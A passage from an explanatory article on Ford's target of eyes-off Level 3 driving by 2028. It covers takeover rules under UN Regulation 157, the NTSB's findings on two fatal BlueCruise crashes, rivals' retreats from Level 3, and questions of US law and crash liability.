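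Point-to-point driving will need new cameras that the Fathom will not have at launch, Levin wrote in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, citing The Verge. Perez also reported that the truck would need additional sensors, and that Ford had given no date or price for an upgrade. Early buyers may therefore have to pay for new hardware or go without point-to-point driving. Owners of existing BlueCruise cars will receive further updates but not the on-ramp to off-ramp feature.

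The missing cameras alone don't show whether an early Fathom could become eyes-off. A car needs a good view to the sides to cross a city junction, where a cyclist may come from any direction, but Level 3 driving on a highway mainly requires seeing far ahead. Level 3 also requires backups for the steering, brakes and power, and a reliable way to check that the driver can respond to a takeover request. The accounts by Levin and Perez list no such backups. Ford had good reason to leave them out of a truck at this price, since the human driver is the backup in a Level 2 system. Adding them later would be much harder than adding software.

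Field promised eyes-off driving for the platform, which will carry several vehicles, and did not name the Fathom. Ford could meet the target without updating the trucks sold in 2027, by offering the feature on a later model or on a more expensive version of the pickup with extra sensors. That seems more likely than an update, though Ford has not said which it intends.

It is also unclear how important the date still was to Ford by December. Neither Levin nor Perez mentioned eyes-off driving in their reports on the second-generation system. 中财网 wrote that Ford plans Level 3 on the platform in 2028, but didn't say whether Ford had repeated the date that day or the site had taken it from the January announcement.

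## What safety evidence and rivals' experience say about the target

Whichever vehicle Ford chooses, its eyes-off system will sometimes have to return control to a person who has stopped watching the road. Ford has said little about how it will manage this handover. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the steps for highway systems that drive at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). It does not bind carmakers in the United States, but it is a useful guide to what a handover involves.

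### The takeover problem

Suppose a driver is reading at 70 mph when the car detects roadworks that are not on its map. The regulation requires the system to issue a takeover request at once. Any film playing on the car's own screen must stop at the same moment, though the system cannot stop the driver from looking at a phone or a paper book. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop in the lane unless the traffic requires it. It must make the warning more urgent within four seconds.

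Meanwhile the driver must put the book down, look up, work out where the other vehicles are and take the wheel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before it begins stopping. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, firm but well short of an emergency stop. It may stop in its own lane, or on the shoulder if it can change lanes safely. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may begin stopping immediately.

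At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a ten-second handover takes about 313 metres, nearly a fifth of a mile. Braking to a stop at the normal limit adds another 122 metres. A car that held its speed while waiting for an unresponsive driver would need about 435 metres in total.

The car can plan a takeover in advance if the problem is on its map. The regulation requires it to warn the driver early enough that it can still stop before a known event, such as the end of the approved highway. But if the car first detects a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, it will get there in less than five seconds, before the driver has a reasonable chance to understand the scene. The car itself has to brake or steer around the obstacle. A takeover request works only when there is time to spare, so a Level 3 system cannot use its driver as an emergency backup the way a Level 2 system does.

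The car must also check that the driver is fit to take over. The regulation requires at least two signs that the driver is available in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. In 2023 Farley imagined commuters sleeping in their cars, which these requirements rule out.

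### The fatal BlueCruise crashes

An eyes-off Ford will therefore have to detect obstacles without the driver's help and assess the driver's condition. Today's BlueCruise did neither in two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Each time, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

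The first crash happened on Interstate 10 in San Antonio on February 24, 2024. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. A car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the way, but the Ford struck the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, while the Ford covered about 167 metres, he looked at the road for a total of at most 0.4 seconds.

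BlueCruise nevertheless classed him as attentive. It warns drivers after they look away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so he could look at the navigation screen almost all the time without triggering an alert.

Eight days later, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, a Mach-E doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. The NTSB found that alcohol, and perhaps cannabis, had impaired the Mach-E's driver and that she was probably using a phone. If she held it at the top of the steering wheel, the camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road behind it. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

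The cars failed to slow down partly because Ford designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control, which controls the car's speed, to ignore stationary vehicles at highway speeds. The NTSB put the threshold at 65 mph, while *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, put it at 62. Ford's reason was that sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking works separately and was switched on in both cars, but it needs high confidence that an obstacle is real. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to reach that confidence in conditions like these.

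Ford could therefore truthfully tell CNN, in a statement carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." The equipment worked as intended, but the design relied on the driver to respond to stopped vehicles, and the monitoring system meant to keep the driver watching was easy to satisfy.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. It also cited the car's inability to detect the Honda in the San Antonio crash and Ford's failure to restrain the car's speed in the Philadelphia crash. It recommended that Ford count repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and set tighter limits on speeding. The agency cannot require Ford to make these changes.

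NHTSA, which can order a recall, opened an investigation in April 2024. In January 2025 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. Ford answered the agency's questions that August and amended some answers in September, according to a letter from Frascaroli (2025), the head of Ford's automotive safety office. CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* still described federal investigations as ongoing in March 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or ordered a recall since.

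### What Level 2 crashes can show about Level 3

These crashes cannot show how often an eyes-off Ford would crash. Both cars ran the first version of BlueCruise, and Latitude has since designed new hardware and software. Two crashes are also too few to establish a rate, and Ford's count may be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum for Mach-E owners.

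Even a good safety record would not show that the car can drive unsupervised, because a Level 2 record measures the car and its driver together. NHTSA gathered 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents involving BlueCruise and a related hands-on Ford system. It found a pattern of complaints that the car had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver or the emergency brakes had to intervene forcefully. Where an alert driver braked in time, the incident led to a complaint rather than a crash, but a driver reading a book could not have helped. Ford's billion hands-free miles are therefore weak evidence that it can remove driver supervision. The number of times drivers had to intervene would be more informative.

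The crashes do show a problem that Ford has to solve by 2028, because an eyes-off car must not ignore stationary vehicles above 62 mph. Even braking at 5 metres per second squared, the point at which the UN regulation begins to treat a stop as an emergency, a car needs about 98 metres to stop from 70 mph. At night, it must recognise an unlit vehicle from farther away than that, without braking needlessly for bridges. If the car ahead hides a stopped vehicle until the last moment and then swerves, the Ford's sensors may not detect the obstacle in time, and the only defence is to leave a longer gap.

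Lidar would help because it works in the dark, but Ford has not committed to using it. A spokesperson said only that owning the whole system gave the company "a lot of flexibility in the future" (George, 2026, *Ford's $30,000 EV Truck Platform Will Get Eyes-Off Driving In 2028*).

Driver monitoring also has to change, because the present five-second rule is useless in a Level 3 car. The system must instead detect whether the driver is awake and able to drive. The Mach-E's camera system was not built to detect drowsiness or impairment. The Philadelphia driver might have been safer in a car that did all the driving, but only until she had to take over.

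Research on how people behave in supervised cars adds to the concern. The NTSB cited 2018 work by Victor and colleagues, which found that drivers could see a hazard coming and still leave it to the automation, so a warning that gets drivers to look up may not get them to act. The agency also cited a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, which found that drivers did considerably more non-driving activities with a carmaker's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its older one. If that holds for Ford, the second-generation BlueCruise will need better monitoring than the current one just to be as safe at Level 2. Neither study measured how well people take over from a Level 3 system after an hour of reading, which is the evidence Ford would need to publish.

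### Rivals that have tried Level 3

Ford can also learn from companies that have already sold eyes-off driving, most of which have stopped. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. WardsAuto reported that it worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada. In Germany, Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h (59 mph).

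In January 2026, a week after Ford announced its 2028 date, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had withdrawn Drive Pilot for the time being. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation and the system's value to customers. It is replacing Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that also handles city traffic. It is still pursuing Level 3 and is working on a version for speeds of up to 81 mph.

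BMW is dropping its eyes-off system, Personal Pilot, from the updated 7 Series. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed. S&P Global (2026), which reported his remarks, added that Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Fiat, had shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025. It also reported that customers in Germany had paid €6,000 to €7,000 for eyes-off driving that was of limited use and regularly switched itself off.

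These retreats are less damaging to Ford's plan than they look. A system that stops working at 40 mph is for traffic jams, not the open highways where F-150 owners mostly use BlueCruise. Mercedes and BMW showed that few people will pay thousands for eyes-off driving they can seldom use, but they did not test whether people would pay for it at highway speed. They chose low speeds because a car at 40 mph needs about a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 70. Ford's product would therefore be more attractive but much harder to make safe.

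General Motors also plans to introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, starting on highways with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV (GM, 2025). The car will combine lidar, radar and cameras, and turquoise lights on the dashboard and mirrors will show when the driver may look away. In March 2026 the company began testing with 200 vehicles on highways in California and Michigan, each with a driver ready to take over, according to Kelley Blue Book's *GM Begins Testing Eyes-Off Driving*. GM was still aiming for 2028 in July, when Jennings (2026) wrote in *GM Plans to Bring Eyes-Off Driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028* that, besides its sensors, the system needed duplicate controls, a more powerful computer and far more extensive testing.

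General Motors has disclosed its sensors, its first vehicle and a test fleet, while Ford has disclosed none of these for its eyes-off system. GM is also starting with an expensive car, which makes the added cost easier to absorb. The Escalade IQ that InsideEVs tested cost about $140,000, George noted, roughly five times the starting price of the Fathom. If the extra equipment cost $10,000 (a hypothetical figure), it would add 7% to the price of that Cadillac and 35% to the price of the cheapest Fathom. Ford may put eyes-off driving on a more expensive model, but then it would be harder to describe the system as "available for the many", as Field did.

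### The case for supervised driving

Many carmakers now think supervised point-to-point driving is the better product. Mercedes plans to launch its system in the United States in spring 2027, Levin reported, and BMW will start in Germany the same year. The electric carmaker Rivian plans a wide release in 2027, while Stellantis and Nissan are buying the technology from Wayve, a British developer. Ford has similar plans for BlueCruise.

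The commercial argument for a supervised system is strong. It can help on nearly every trip, including short ones that never reach a highway. It does not need the full backup systems that, according to WardsAuto, are the main thing Mercedes must add to reach Level 3. Because the driver is already watching when the system encounters a situation it cannot handle, the carmaker can sell it before it is reliable enough to work alone.

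The counterargument is that supervised driving may be less tiring but gives the driver no time back. A Level 2 driver has to supervise the car for the whole trip and cannot read the book or watch the film that Farley has promised. General Motors makes the same case. Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025) quotes a company remark that its system "allows you to do something else at that time", such as work or watching television.

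Whether that time is worth the price depends on how much of it a driver gets. If Ford charged $2,000 a year for eyes-off driving (again an invented price), someone who used it for 100 hours would pay $20 an hour, which a long-distance commuter might find cheap. Someone who used it for 11 hours, roughly what the average BlueCruise vehicle seems to have logged in total, would pay about $180 an hour. People may use eyes-off driving more than BlueCruise because they gain more from it, but frequent takeover requests would quickly spoil the benefit, as the German customers found.

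Ford can pursue both products because Latitude can use much of the same software in each, but it has to divide its engineers' time between them. City driving requires work on cyclists, junctions and traffic lights, and little of that work helps develop highway Level 3. If rivals' supervised systems sell well in 2027, Ford will be under pressure to put its effort into supervised driving.

### The law, and who pays after a crash

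American law does not forbid Ford's plan, but it makes a national launch difficult. The federal government has no separate licence for Level 3 cars. Ford must certify its own car, report certain crashes involving automation to NHTSA, and recall the car if it proves defective. The Department of Transportation has issued four versions of a policy on Levels 3 to 5, but these are only guidance. A forthcoming federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, so Ford will have to improve its detection of stationary vehicles whether or not it sells eyes-off driving.

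Each state decides whether and how people may use an eyes-off car on its roads. California's permit is only one requirement, and Mercedes never expanded beyond California and Nevada. General Motors says its own launch depends on what each state permits. BlueCruise works on more than 130,000 miles of highway, and an eyes-off version might at first cover only part of that network. The car would have to issue a takeover request before crossing from a state that allows eyes-off driving into one that does not.

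Responsibility for a crash is less settled. At Level 2 it rests mainly with the driver, as the prosecution in Philadelphia shows, although a victim can still sue the carmaker over a defective design. WardsAuto wrote that at Level 3 the vehicle assumes legal responsibility for driving under set conditions, but a vehicle can't be sued, so in practice a claim would fall on the manufacturer, the driver or both. Federal law has traditionally left that question to the states and their courts. Field did not say in his brief promise of eyes-off driving whether Ford would accept liability.

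Disputes are most likely over the handover. If a car hits a barrier six seconds after a takeover request and the driver has not touched the wheel, the system was still driving, and the manufacturer looks responsible. If the driver grabbed the wheel at five seconds and swerved into the barrier, the manufacturer will blame the driver, whose lawyer will answer that the warning came too late. A court would need a precise record of who was in control, and the UN regulation requires a data recorder to provide one. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored what BlueCruise detected saved nothing about the collision, possibly because it lost power. No federal rule required it to save that data.

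Liability would also add to Ford's costs. If 200,000 Fords each drove 5,000 eyes-off miles a year, they would cover a billion miles. At the average American driver's rate of about one death per 100 million miles, they would be involved in about ten deaths a year. The true number should be lower because highways are safer than other roads, and Ford would not be at fault in every case. But drivers' own insurers now handle most such claims, and with eyes-off driving many would come to Ford, which would have to recover the cost through a subscription or the price of an inexpensive truck.
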